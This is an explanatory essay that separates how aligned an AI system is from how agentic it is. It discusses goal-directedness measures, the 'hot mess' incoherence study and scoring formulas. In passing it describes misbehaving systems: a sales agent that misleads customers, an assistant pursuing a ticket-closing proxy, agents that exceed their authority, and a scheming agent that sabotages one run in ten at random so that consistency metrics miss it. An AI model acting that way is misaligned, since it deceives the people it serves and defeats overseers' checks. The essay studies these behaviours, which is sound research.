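# How aligned an AI system is and how much of an agent it is: two separate judgments

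## The two questions and why they are often merged

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Researchers treat alignment as a matter of degree, so a developer may call a system "mostly aligned" because of its long record of good behaviour. That phrase can merge two questions. One is how much the system pursues goals at all, which is a question about its agency. The other is how well whatever it pursues matches what people want.

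Suppose, with invented figures, that 98% of a chatbot's answers to single questions are acceptable. Now consider an AI agent, here meaning a program built around a similar language model, with tools for running code, browsing and sending messages. Suppose it works alone for a whole day and 98% of its steps are acceptable. By this measure, the two are equally well aligned.

But a day's work might take 200 steps. If an agent gets 98% of steps right and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a day without one is 0.98^200, or a little under 2%. For 98% of its days to be free of mistakes, it could make only about one in 10,000 steps. Chatbots often cause harm through people who act on the output, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) points out, whereas agents can cause it directly, for example by hacking a website. A reader can discard a chatbot's bad answer, but some agent actions, such as sending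 an email, can't be undone. The percentage also counts a misspelt file name and a deleted database as one mistake each. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's Claude models, found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent could get all of those wrong and still score above 98%. The score also doesn't distinguish blunders from signs that the system is pursuing a different goal.

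### Agency, capability and scope

A system's degree of agency is how far it pursues goals on its own, steadily and over long periods, with real effect on the world. One component is goal-directedness, which is how well an observer can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of this. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person directing or checking it. Reach is how much its actions change the world. The length of its plans is how far ahead it takes its later choices into account when making present ones.

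*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar list and adds underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. In its example, a person writing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text, while a more agentic system does all of this given only the topic. There is still no agreed list. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that "agent" lacks a standard definition and organises its own account around five dimensions, including learning and coherence over time.

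Most of these accounts describe agency as a profile. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, picture each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions. They place a sponge larva low in that space because it has no proper nervous system and cannot plan, although it swims toward light and finds a spot on the reef to anchor. "High agency" then means ranking high on most dimensions together, and ranking high on only one is not enough. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues deny them agency because the robots act only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

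Capability is distinct from agency. It is what a system can achieve when it tries, whatever it is trying to do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, reach), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has complete mastery of its game but gets a 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only the outcome of a game of Go. A system can also have an ability without acting from it. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on when AI systems would seek power, notes that a language model might be capable of planning without planning being what drives its output.

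Scope is the tasks, permissions and freedom from supervision that people give a system. It is distinct from capability, just as an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, builds on that parallel. It rates what an agent can do on one five-level scale and what the company allows it to do on another, and the capability level only sets a ceiling on the permission level. The same skill can deserve different permissions in a code repository, where an agent's changes are reversible, than in an industrial chemical process, where its commands are not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates scope from capability by holding the model, its tools and the user's request fixed and varying only the user's role, from operator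 to observer.

In practice, people seem to grant AI systems less autonomy than the systems could use. A February 2026 study by Anthropic compared an outside estimate of what Claude Opus 4.5 can do with how long its coding product works unattended. The estimate was that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest stretches of unattended work lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. Anthropic concedes that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since one measures task difficulty and the other elapsed time, but it interprets them, along with other evidence, as showing this gap.

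Scope does affect agency. Giving a model a browser and letting it run unattended immediately increases its autonomy and reach without changing the model itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one underlying model can have very different profiles in different settings. The model's goal-directedness may stay the same, so a low-agency deployment may contain a system that would pursue a goal quite persistently if someone lifted the restrictions.

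The usual tests do little to separate capability from agency. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that agent benchmarks mix intelligence with agency because they mostly record reasoning, choice of tools and the share of tasks completed. They add that even Vending-Bench, which exposes agents' failure to stay consistent over long periods, gives no way of measuring agency separately. Lassiter and Bent find the same fault in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose nine benchmarks test specific skills such as solving programming problems. An agent that fails a forty-step task may have lacked the skill for step twelve, or it may have been able to do every step but stopped checking its work, and its score would be the same in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, conclude that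 task performance reflects capability more than goal-directedness, since an agent that is bad at measuring may build a poor tower of blocks even when doing its best.

There is a respectable reason for the mixing. Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence had to evolve together, because a creature gets the feedback it learns from by acting on the world. They cite AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which played better as its developers removed human input. If they are right, agency and intelligence will often rise together, and one will be a rough gauge of the other, though AlphaGo's profile shows how rough that gauge can be.

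### Alignment, whole and partial

A system's degree of alignment is how closely its aims or behaviour match what the relevant people want. Researchers disagree about whether to judge alignment by aims or by behaviour.

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is intent alignment, and it concerns only the AI's motives. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get what the person wanted, even though it was wrong about the fruit. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the converse, that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want.

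Scientists have little understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much of the field therefore uses a plainer definition in practice and takes alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The apple-buyer is not aligned in this behavioural sense, though a system with bad motives would count as aligned if it behaved perfectly.

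*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that such disputes are often about which thing researchers want to align, and not only about the standard it should meet. The paper also points out that in the simplest behavioural sense, where a system is aligned when it does what people want, aligning it means making it better at its tasks, so alignment includes capability. The intent sense ties alignment to agency instead, because it applies only to a system that is trying to do something. Christiano partly acknowledges this when he remarks in an aside that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low capabilities.

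On either reading, bad outcomes alone are poor evidence of misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that if every harmful outcome counts as misalignment, misalignment can explain any failure and no test could refute that explanation. The paper recommends specifying the alignment target before looking at what happened.

Even with a fixed target, a system can be partly aligned in at least three ways. For example, a customer-service assistant that scores 98% on a test of 100 requests could be partly aligned in any of these ways.

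An AI system may have nothing wrong with its aims and still fail on rare occasions, as when two of its replies go wrong more or less by chance. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) sets a standard that suits this case. It argues that the most anyone can expect of powerful general agents is behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects.

An AI system's aims may differ slightly from what people want. For example, a customer service assistant might aim to close tickets when the company wanted it to solve customers' problems. Closed tickets are a proxy, an imperfect stand-in that the system pursues in place of the company's goal. In 98 cases out of 100, the assistant does both. In the other two, it closes the ticket although the customer's problem remains.

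A system may also be right in some domains and wrong in others. It might handle billing and deliveries without fault but get refunds wrong every time, in a test where refunds come up twice. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers a natural way to describe this by representing human intention as a collection of separate requirements instead of one objective. A system can then satisfy many requirements and miss others. The paper leaves open when success on the requirements used in training will extend to new ones.

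The three assistants are easy to tell apart once the work changes. If half the requests are about refunds, the third one's score falls to 50%, while the first one's hardly changes. The ticket-closer's score depends on how often it can close a ticket without helping the customer, and a more resourceful assistant might find many more chances to do that than the test contained.

### What the orthogonality thesis separates

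The best-known argument for separating questions about an AI's abilities from questions about its aims is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so Bostrom can describe a superb planner that only wants to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

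It follows that greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals. Bostrom also notes limits to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motivations, and a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals may be very hard to build. For example, he says it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a goal that respects human beings.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis settles less about the relation between agency and alignment than people sometimes suppose. Its two axes are intelligence and final goals, and every point on the graph represents an agent. Bostrom does not ask what happens as a system becomes less of an agent, or whether "its final goal" still refers to anything by then. He does say that for an agent to have a set of motivations, they may need to be properly connected to the way it makes decisions. This suggests that the phrase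 might not refer to anything in some systems, since a system could be good at prediction and lack that connection. Treating agency and alignment as separate scales therefore requires a further argument, and it is easiest to start with cases.

### Four combinations

| | Poorly aligned | Well aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Low agency** | A chatbot that flatters users about their medical symptoms, one reply at a time | A robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room and switches on when the floor is dusty |
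| **High agency** | A sales agent that works unsupervised for weeks and raises revenue by misleading customers | A driverless taxi that takes passengers where they asked to go, safely and within the law |

The systems in the bottom row need similar abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo driverless car a 4 out of 5 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, because it acts physically among other road users and has to balance safety, speed and comfort without a person at the wheel. The sales agent would need a similar level of planning. The two systems differ in whether the people concerned would endorse what they are doing.

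The top row is harder to defend. The vacuum cleaner does what its owner wants, which is enough to make it aligned in the behavioural sense. In the intent sense, it is aligned only if it is *trying* to clean the floor. Chai and Railton would grant it some agency, as long as we remember how limited its profile is, but a sceptic can reply that it is just a machine that works. The same doubt applies to the flattering chatbot, which is badly aligned. It may have a slightly wrong aim (approval instead of accuracy), or it may just have a habit.

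People who accept the table still disagree about how its two dimensions relate. Boddy and Joseph think agency can be measured on its own and want regulators to measure it. Others doubt that the top row means much, and think a system can be called aligned or misaligned only once it pursues something fairly steadily. A third view is that agency magnifies misalignment, so that a slightly wrong aim does little damage in a chatbot but a great deal in a system that can act on it for weeks. *Bounded Alignment* counters that people can and must tolerate small misalignments, as they do in one another. Some would limit agency to what the available alignment can support. Zheng and colleagues do roughly this when they give a capable agent a narrow permission, and Boddy and Joseph have it in mind when they propose legal ceilings on agency. A person can hold several of these views together. Carlsmith,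 for one, wants to shape both the motivations of AI systems and their options, much as societies deal with crime by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

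## Measuring the two separately

One way to show that agency and alignment are separate is to measure one and find that the result doesn't determine the other. Researchers can do this for goal-directedness, at least in small test worlds. The clearest example is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines MEG for any system whose choices and their effects we can draw as a causal diagram.

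### Goal-directedness as predictability

MEG is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the view that people are justified in saying a system has a goal to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behaviour. For example, a chess program's opponent can better predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win, whatever is happening inside it.

MacDermott and colleagues measure this as how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. The observer first identifies the system's decisions, what the system can detect when it makes them, and a candidate goal. The goal is expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome.

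The observer then needs a prediction of what a system with that goal would do. Predicting perfect play would be too strict, because a clumsy agent can have a goal too. So for every average level of success the system could reach, the observer works out the most random pattern of behaviour that reaches exactly that level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) Choosing the most random pattern means assuming nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. Finally, the observer finds the pattern that best predicts the system's real choices and subtracts the accuracy of a pure guess. In symbols:

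MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is a decision, o is what the system observes before making it, n is the number of options, and m is one of the observer's patterns. The term m(d | o) is the probability that m gives to the choice the system made. Σ sums over the decisions, and E averages over the system's real behaviour.

In simple cases the patterns differ only in one number, β, and the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). At β = 0, all options are equally likely. The best option becomes more likely as β rises, and the worst becomes more likely as β falls below zero.

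The score can't be negative, because an observer can always resort to guessing. It is zero for a system that chooses completely at random. Its maximum is the sum of log n over all the decisions, which a system reaches if it always takes the uniquely best action or always takes the uniquely worst one.

A system also scores zero towards anything it cannot affect. A thermometer's reading closely follows the temperature of a room but has no effect on it. Every way of behaving therefore achieves the same average result, and the most random pattern that achieves it is a pure guess. Supposing that the thermometer is trying to keep the room warm doesn't help an observer predict its readings any better than that guess.

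### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse can tell which before it moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the candidate goal assigns +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The pattern that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse's usual move and 0.2 to the other, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 in natural logarithms. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice.

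A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the observer can predict it exactly as well by setting β to −log 2.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG | Signed version |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50%, at random | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 | −0.69 |

If the mouse's owner wants it to find cheese, the 80% mouse is mostly aligned, in the behavioural sense, and the 20% mouse is mostly misaligned. Both score 0.19 for goal-directedness, so the owner cannot tell from the score which mouse is which.

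MacDermott and colleagues intend this. They say MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's results are an accident, and avoiding cheese four times out of five is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it. They also describe a signed version for anyone who would prefer to call the second mouse negatively goal-directed. It multiplies the score by −1 whenever the system does worse than a random one would. With the owner's goal as the candidate, the size of the signed score shows how goal-directed the mouse is about cheese, and the sign shows whether it seeks or avoids cheese.

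The signed version works only if the mouse cares about cheese. A third mouse might always run left because the left side is darker. It would get the cheese half the time by luck, and its score for cheese would be zero with or without the sign, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. If an observer tested for darkness instead, it would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be misleadingly low if nobody includes the system's real target among the candidates, so a low score is not evidence that the system lacks goal-directedness.

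The measure can also overstate how goal-directed a system is. If the list of candidate goals is rich enough, one of them will be to do exactly what the system does, and any system that behaves without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards that goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very insightful, although this is the most convenient way to test a chatbot.

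The ceiling also causes trouble because it rises with the size of the decision problem. If the 80% mouse makes ten separate choices, its score rises to 1.93, well above the 0.69 of the mouse that made one choice perfectly. The score is best understood as an amount of evidence, and a longer task provides more of it. The scores of a chatbot that answers one question and an agent that takes 200 steps would therefore not be comparable.

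### From toy worlds to language models

The experiments so far are small. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which an agent tries to reach a goal without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. When they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the agent's MEG score fell towards zero, as it should. The calculation may be intractable in bigger settings, and it requires being able to try different behaviours in the environment. Two almost identical agents can also get very different scores if a single early difference sends them to different parts of the world.

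A second CliffWorld experiment bears more directly on alignment. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and tested agents that pursued it perfectly. The agents' scores towards this official goal fell, because an easier goal makes success weaker evidence of trying. The researchers also used an algorithm to find the goal that best predicted each agent's behaviour, and the scores towards that goal stayed high. The agents were heading for the nearest goal squares and ignoring the rest.

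MEG doesn't measure alignment directly, and the gap between those two scores doesn't measure misalignment either. These agents scored low towards the intended goal and high towards another one even though they were doing the official task as well as anyone could. The gap appeared because the task was easy.

Inferring a system's aims from its goal-directedness is also difficult. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through certain intermediate steps, it will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards those steps as towards the outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal for next week by watching what happens tomorrow, but an intermediate step can also look like a final aim. An agent that raises money for a hospital and one that just wants money could look the same until it was time to spend the money.

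In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure that needs no candidate goal. They compare two ways of producing behaviour. The first picks behaviour at random. The second picks a random goal and then finds behaviour that is nearly optimal for it. A system's goal-directedness is how many times more likely its behaviour is under the second method than under the first. In another version, the random goals are sparse, meaning that only a few states carry any reward, so doing well takes planning ahead.

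A high score here means that the system behaves as if it were pursuing some goal. We can infer even less from it than from a high MEG score, because nobody has specified the goal. But the score does have some bearing on risk. In tests on thousands of tiny worlds with ten states each, high-scoring behaviour tended to involve staying on the move and reaching states with many exits, both of which earlier work had linked to seeking power.

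Xu and Rivera then tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They trained some copies on feedback about every token (a token is a word or part of a word) and others on feedback about only one token in each text, as a stand-in for sparse goals. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds, even when the models had trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the classifier detects a real difference in training. Whether it detects goal-directedness depends on the analogy between sparse feedback on text and a far-sighted goal, which is weak.

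Everitt and colleagues' test is more practical for current language models. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They measure those abilities on subtasks, estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compare that estimate with its actual performance. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell short of full goal-directedness.

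This deals with the problem of capability, but it partly mixes agency with alignment because the experimenter supplies the goal. A model that ignored the task to steadily pursue another goal would get the same low score as a model that stopped working on it halfway through. In terms of the mouse example, Everitt and colleagues measure how hard the mouse tries to get the cheese, so a mouse that prefers the dark scores badly.

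Looking inside the model might help to tell those cases apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers first check what the agent can do, then alter its surroundings and give it several goals at once. They also use probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, to recover what the agent believes about its surroundings and which steps it plans to take. They can then ask whether its actions make sense given those beliefs, a question about agency that doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the plan.

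### Consistent and inconsistent failure

Another line of work classifies the failures of AI systems. A system that does something unwanted might be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it might just be erratic.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a 2023 blog post that more intelligent things tend to be more erratic. He called this the "hot mess" theory and supported it with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. In every category, the entries one group considered more intelligent were those the other considered less coherent.

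The survey records impressions, and it treats two questions as one: how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A single goal explains a thermostat, which does one thing, better than it explains a large company, which does thousands of things but may do most of them well. The people who ranked the company lower may only have been judging it to be more complicated.

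Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

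Suppose that, in one of the study's coding tasks, a model's code passes a certain test on a share p of attempts. Its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is p. Over many tests, incoherence is roughly the chance that a second attempt would pass a test that the first attempt failed.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They ran the experiments in summer 2025, so all these models are now well behind the best ones.

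The clearest result is that a model's errors were more incoherent on questions it reasoned about for longer. The same was true of coding tasks in which it took more actions. On one safety question, about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it isn't typical. Still, anyone who asked the question only once would have mistaken an essentially random answer for the model's attitude to being switched off.

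The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend is noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 showed a similar pattern, except that larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent on the hardest questions. Overall error fell with size in every case.

The researchers also trained very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves downhill on a mathematical surface to its lowest point. As these models got bigger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

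This part of the study best supports measuring agency and alignment separately, because having the right target and pursuing it steadily improved at different rates. It is weaker evidence about which comes first in general, because every example in the training data led to the correct lowest point, so the models never had a wrong target to learn. A customer-service assistant rewarded for closing tickets could learn a wrong target. Hägele and colleagues recognise this. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people meant, and worry that the second part would come to dominate as models improve.

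### What incoherence does and does not measure

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post, much of it about the word "incoherence". The measure is a ratio that doesn't depend on the total amount of error, so a model that makes very few mistakes can count as highly incoherent, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. Critics also thought the abstract overstated the results on model size. They pointed out that for Gemma 3, larger models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions.

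Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They wrote of a model's "incoherence on a task" in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, but use "error-incoherence" throughout the later version of the paper. In the revised summary on Anthropic's website, they describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent". They stand by the ratio because they want to know what errors look like, not how often they occur. They also argue that a model with high variance and low bias is safer, because it probably won't pursue the same unwanted goal from one attempt to the next.

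The other main objection concerned difficulty. Models reason for longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them. If the extra mistakes are slips, and there is no reason for bad aims to become more common on hard questions, slips will account for a larger share of error as reasoning gets longer, in people as well as models.

For each question, Hägele and colleagues compared the attempts in which a model reasoned for longer than its own median with those in which it reasoned for less. Difficulty is the same in both groups, and accuracy was similar, yet incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. One critic replied that the questions themselves could explain this, because a short argument may make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for any of them. The comparison can't rule that out. It also can't show that longer reasoning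 causes incoherence, because confusion may make a model reason for longer.

Another of the study's findings fits this second explanation. When the researchers used developers' settings to have models reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made models erratic, incoherence should have risen.

Even if the result about length is sound, it probably doesn't show that models become less agentic on long tasks. In the mouse example, if finding the cheese is the intended outcome, the formula for the coding tests gives an incoherence of 0.8 for the mouse that finds it 80% of the time and 0.2 for the mouse that avoids it 80% of the time. The two mice are equally goal-directed, and both have a variance of 0.16. Their incoherence differs because the formula divides variance by error, and the second mouse makes more errors. Incoherence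 therefore depends partly on how well a system's behaviour matches what people want, so it can't measure agency independently of alignment.

Because of the same arithmetic, low bias can't rule out scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims. In the discussion of the paper, one of the researchers said that scheming would show up as bias, because the AI would consistently bring about something nobody wanted. But an agent that sabotages one run in ten, at random so that nobody notices a pattern, would pass the relevant test 90% of the time and have an incoherence of 0.9, high enough to count as a hot mess. On a single test, bias makes up most of the error only if the system fails more than half the time.

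Incoherence is still useful to measure. If it is high, running the task again or combining several attempts will help. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, and variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias did not change. They add that averaging is impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent can't undo an action and try it again. If incoherence is low, repetition won't help, and somebody has to find out what the model consistently gets wrong.

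Even "inconsistent between attempts" may be too broad. The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the total combines failures with different causes and remedies.

### Persistence within a single run

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer models. The closest later work examines what happens within a single run, which Hägele and colleagues did not study. Behavior within a run matters more for agency, because pursuing a goal steadily means sticking to it from one step to the next.

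*Coherence Collapse* (2026) analyses 914 failures by coding agents on SWE-bench. In the longest quarter of runs, 63.7% of the failures were what the paper calls coherence collapse, compared with 21.7% in the shortest quarter. In most of these cases the agent was thrashing about in confusion, and the paper points out that the thrashing probably made the runs longer. The hot mess results are open to the same doubt about cause and effect.

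In a smaller group of failures, about one case in ten whether the run was long or short, the agent wrote a correct fix early on and then broke it by trying to improve it. Such an agent has the right goal and does not drift from it. If anything, it works too hard at that goal and has poor judgment about when to stop.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that mistakes also come in clusters. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after an incorrect one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Once an agent had made its first mistake, it failed to recover and solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never mentioned the error in its reasoning.

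An agent can behave inconsistently between runs and still persist in a mistake within each one. Thirty attempts at a task might go wrong in thirty different ways, which would count as high incoherence, even if the agent continues on its mistaken path for a hundred steps in each. Some of the clustering of errors within a run must come from hard stretches of the task, where anyone would make several mistakes in a row, and some from early errors that make later steps impossible to get right. The clustering doesn't show that the agents have acquired wrong goals. But persistence within a single run is what matters to someone whose database an agent is rearranging, and comparing runs won't reveal it.

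### Combining them in one score

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) proposes a formula for combining separate measurements of agency and alignment. Ferreira wrote it with permanently active personal assistants in mind. The formula is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments with it.

The first part is a score for agency, which Ferreira calls the capability score. An evaluator goes through a list of elements that an agent of a given type should have, such as lasting intentions, a sense of what matters in a situation and the ability to revise its behaviour. Each element gets 1 if it is fully present, ½ if it is partly present and 0 if it is absent, and the score is their average, with weights if the evaluator wants them. The second part is a discount for violations, meaning actions that break the agent's rules or exceed the authority that someone has given it:

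aligned score = agency score × exp(−β × total severity of violations)

This β, which is unrelated to the one in MEG, sets how strict the evaluator is, and Ferreira leaves its value open. Violations of a boundary marked as inviolable are an exception, since a single one reduces the whole score to zero.

Multiplying the two parts can give very different systems the same score. With equal weights, Ferreira's ratings of typical systems give a coding agent an agency score of 0.61 and a chat assistant with memory and tools 0.39. With β set to 1, the chat assistant's aligned score is 0.39 if it commits no violations, and the coding agent's is also 0.39 if its violations have a total severity of 0.44. Someone who saw only the final scores couldn't tell the modest assistant, which kept to its instructions and might be ready for more responsibility, from the much more independent agent, which overstepped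 its instructions and needs investigating.

The product can also rise while behaviour gets worse. Suppose the developers of the chat assistant give it as much independence as the coding agent, and it starts committing violations with a total severity of 0.3. Its score rises from 0.39 to 0.45. A company that targeted this score could raise it by increasing agency faster than violations increase. Raising β makes that harder, but then the result depends on a setting that each evaluator chooses.

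The score also depends on how long the agent is observed, because the formula adds up severity over the whole period without dividing by its length. An agent whose violations average 0.01 in severity per step keeps 90% of its score after ten steps and about 14% after 200, although its propensity to break rules hasn't changed. There is a case for using the total, because someone who lets an agent run for longer does face more violations, but it makes a difference in scope look like a difference in alignment.

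The first part isn't purely about agency either. For agents that act on someone's behalf, Ferreira's list includes whether the agent stays within the limits that person set on its authority. An agent that ignores those limits can lose marks in the first part and again through the discount.

Ferreira is aware of most of this, and warns in the same paper that strong agency doesn't guarantee faithful service. Ferreira recommends reporting agency, violations and fit with the person's instructions separately. To measure fit, the paper defines agency loss as the value of the best action the instructions allowed minus the value of the action the agent took, with both values judged against the instructions. A very independent agent and a very passive one can have the same agency loss, so it measures alignment but not agency, which makes it the counterpart of MEG. The evaluator has to know the best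 permitted action, which is easy to arrange in a benchmark but much harder in ordinary use.

Because the formula uses multiplication, a system with almost no agency gets an aligned score close to zero even if it has never done anything wrong. A powerful agent with a long list of violations also scores close to zero. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish having little to align from being badly aligned, and using it means assuming that a weak agent can't be "mostly aligned".

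## Whether a weak agent can be "mostly aligned"

Whether that assumption is right depends on what "mostly aligned" means. People use the phrase to make three different claims: that most of what a system does is acceptable, that its aims are close to what people want, or that it would still behave well if it had more agency. A system can be mostly aligned in one sense but not another, and for a weak agent, some of these senses may not provide an answer.

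### What "mostly" requires

"Mostly" only makes sense for some qualities. Kennedy and McNally (2005) point out in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* that a glass can be mostly full, but it is odd to call a rope mostly long. Fullness has a minimum and a maximum, so a glass can be closer to full than to empty, but length has no maximum. The scale can also measure how much of a thing has the quality, so "the meat is half cooked" can mean either that all of the meat is half done or that half of it is fully done.

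On the record reading, a system's alignment is the share of its actions that are acceptable, from none to all. Any system whose actions people can judge can be placed on this scale, however weak an agent it is.

The aims reading is more like the meat that is half done all the way through, because it measures how far an aim is from the right one. The top of the scale is an exact match and the bottom might be the opposite aim, but that leaves no obvious place for a system with no aim. The mouse that moves at random scores zero on the signed measure, midway between seeking cheese and avoiding it, but this doesn't mean it half wants the cheese.

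On the forecast reading, the scale is the share of situations in which a more agentic version of the system would behave well. Nobody has a list of those situations, though researchers can sample them. "More agency" could also mean either giving the same model more scope, such as tools and permissions, or training it to pursue goals more persistently. A forecast might be right about only one of these.

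### The case that the phrase is empty

The argument that weak agents can't be mostly aligned starts from what it takes to have a goal. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists six traits that make a system goal-directed. Such a system understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers many possible plans, chooses between them by their outcomes, and takes distant and long-term effects into account. Its parts work together to carry out the plan it chooses, and it adapts that plan when circumstances change. Each trait is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator chooses between plans by their outcomes to a small degree, because it reroutes drivers according to traffic.

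Ngo also distinguishes the objectives a system was designed to meet from any goals of its own. A calculator meets its design objective almost perfectly, but it has no goal of giving correct answers, so calling it "aligned" only means that it works. If alignment is instead a match between a system's aims and its owner's wishes, the calculator is neither well nor badly aligned, because it has no aims.

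This point applies to more than simple gadgets. Ngo can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer yet have none of the six traits, because agency consists of abilities that training has to develop. If so, a very capable system could have an excellent record and no significant aims.

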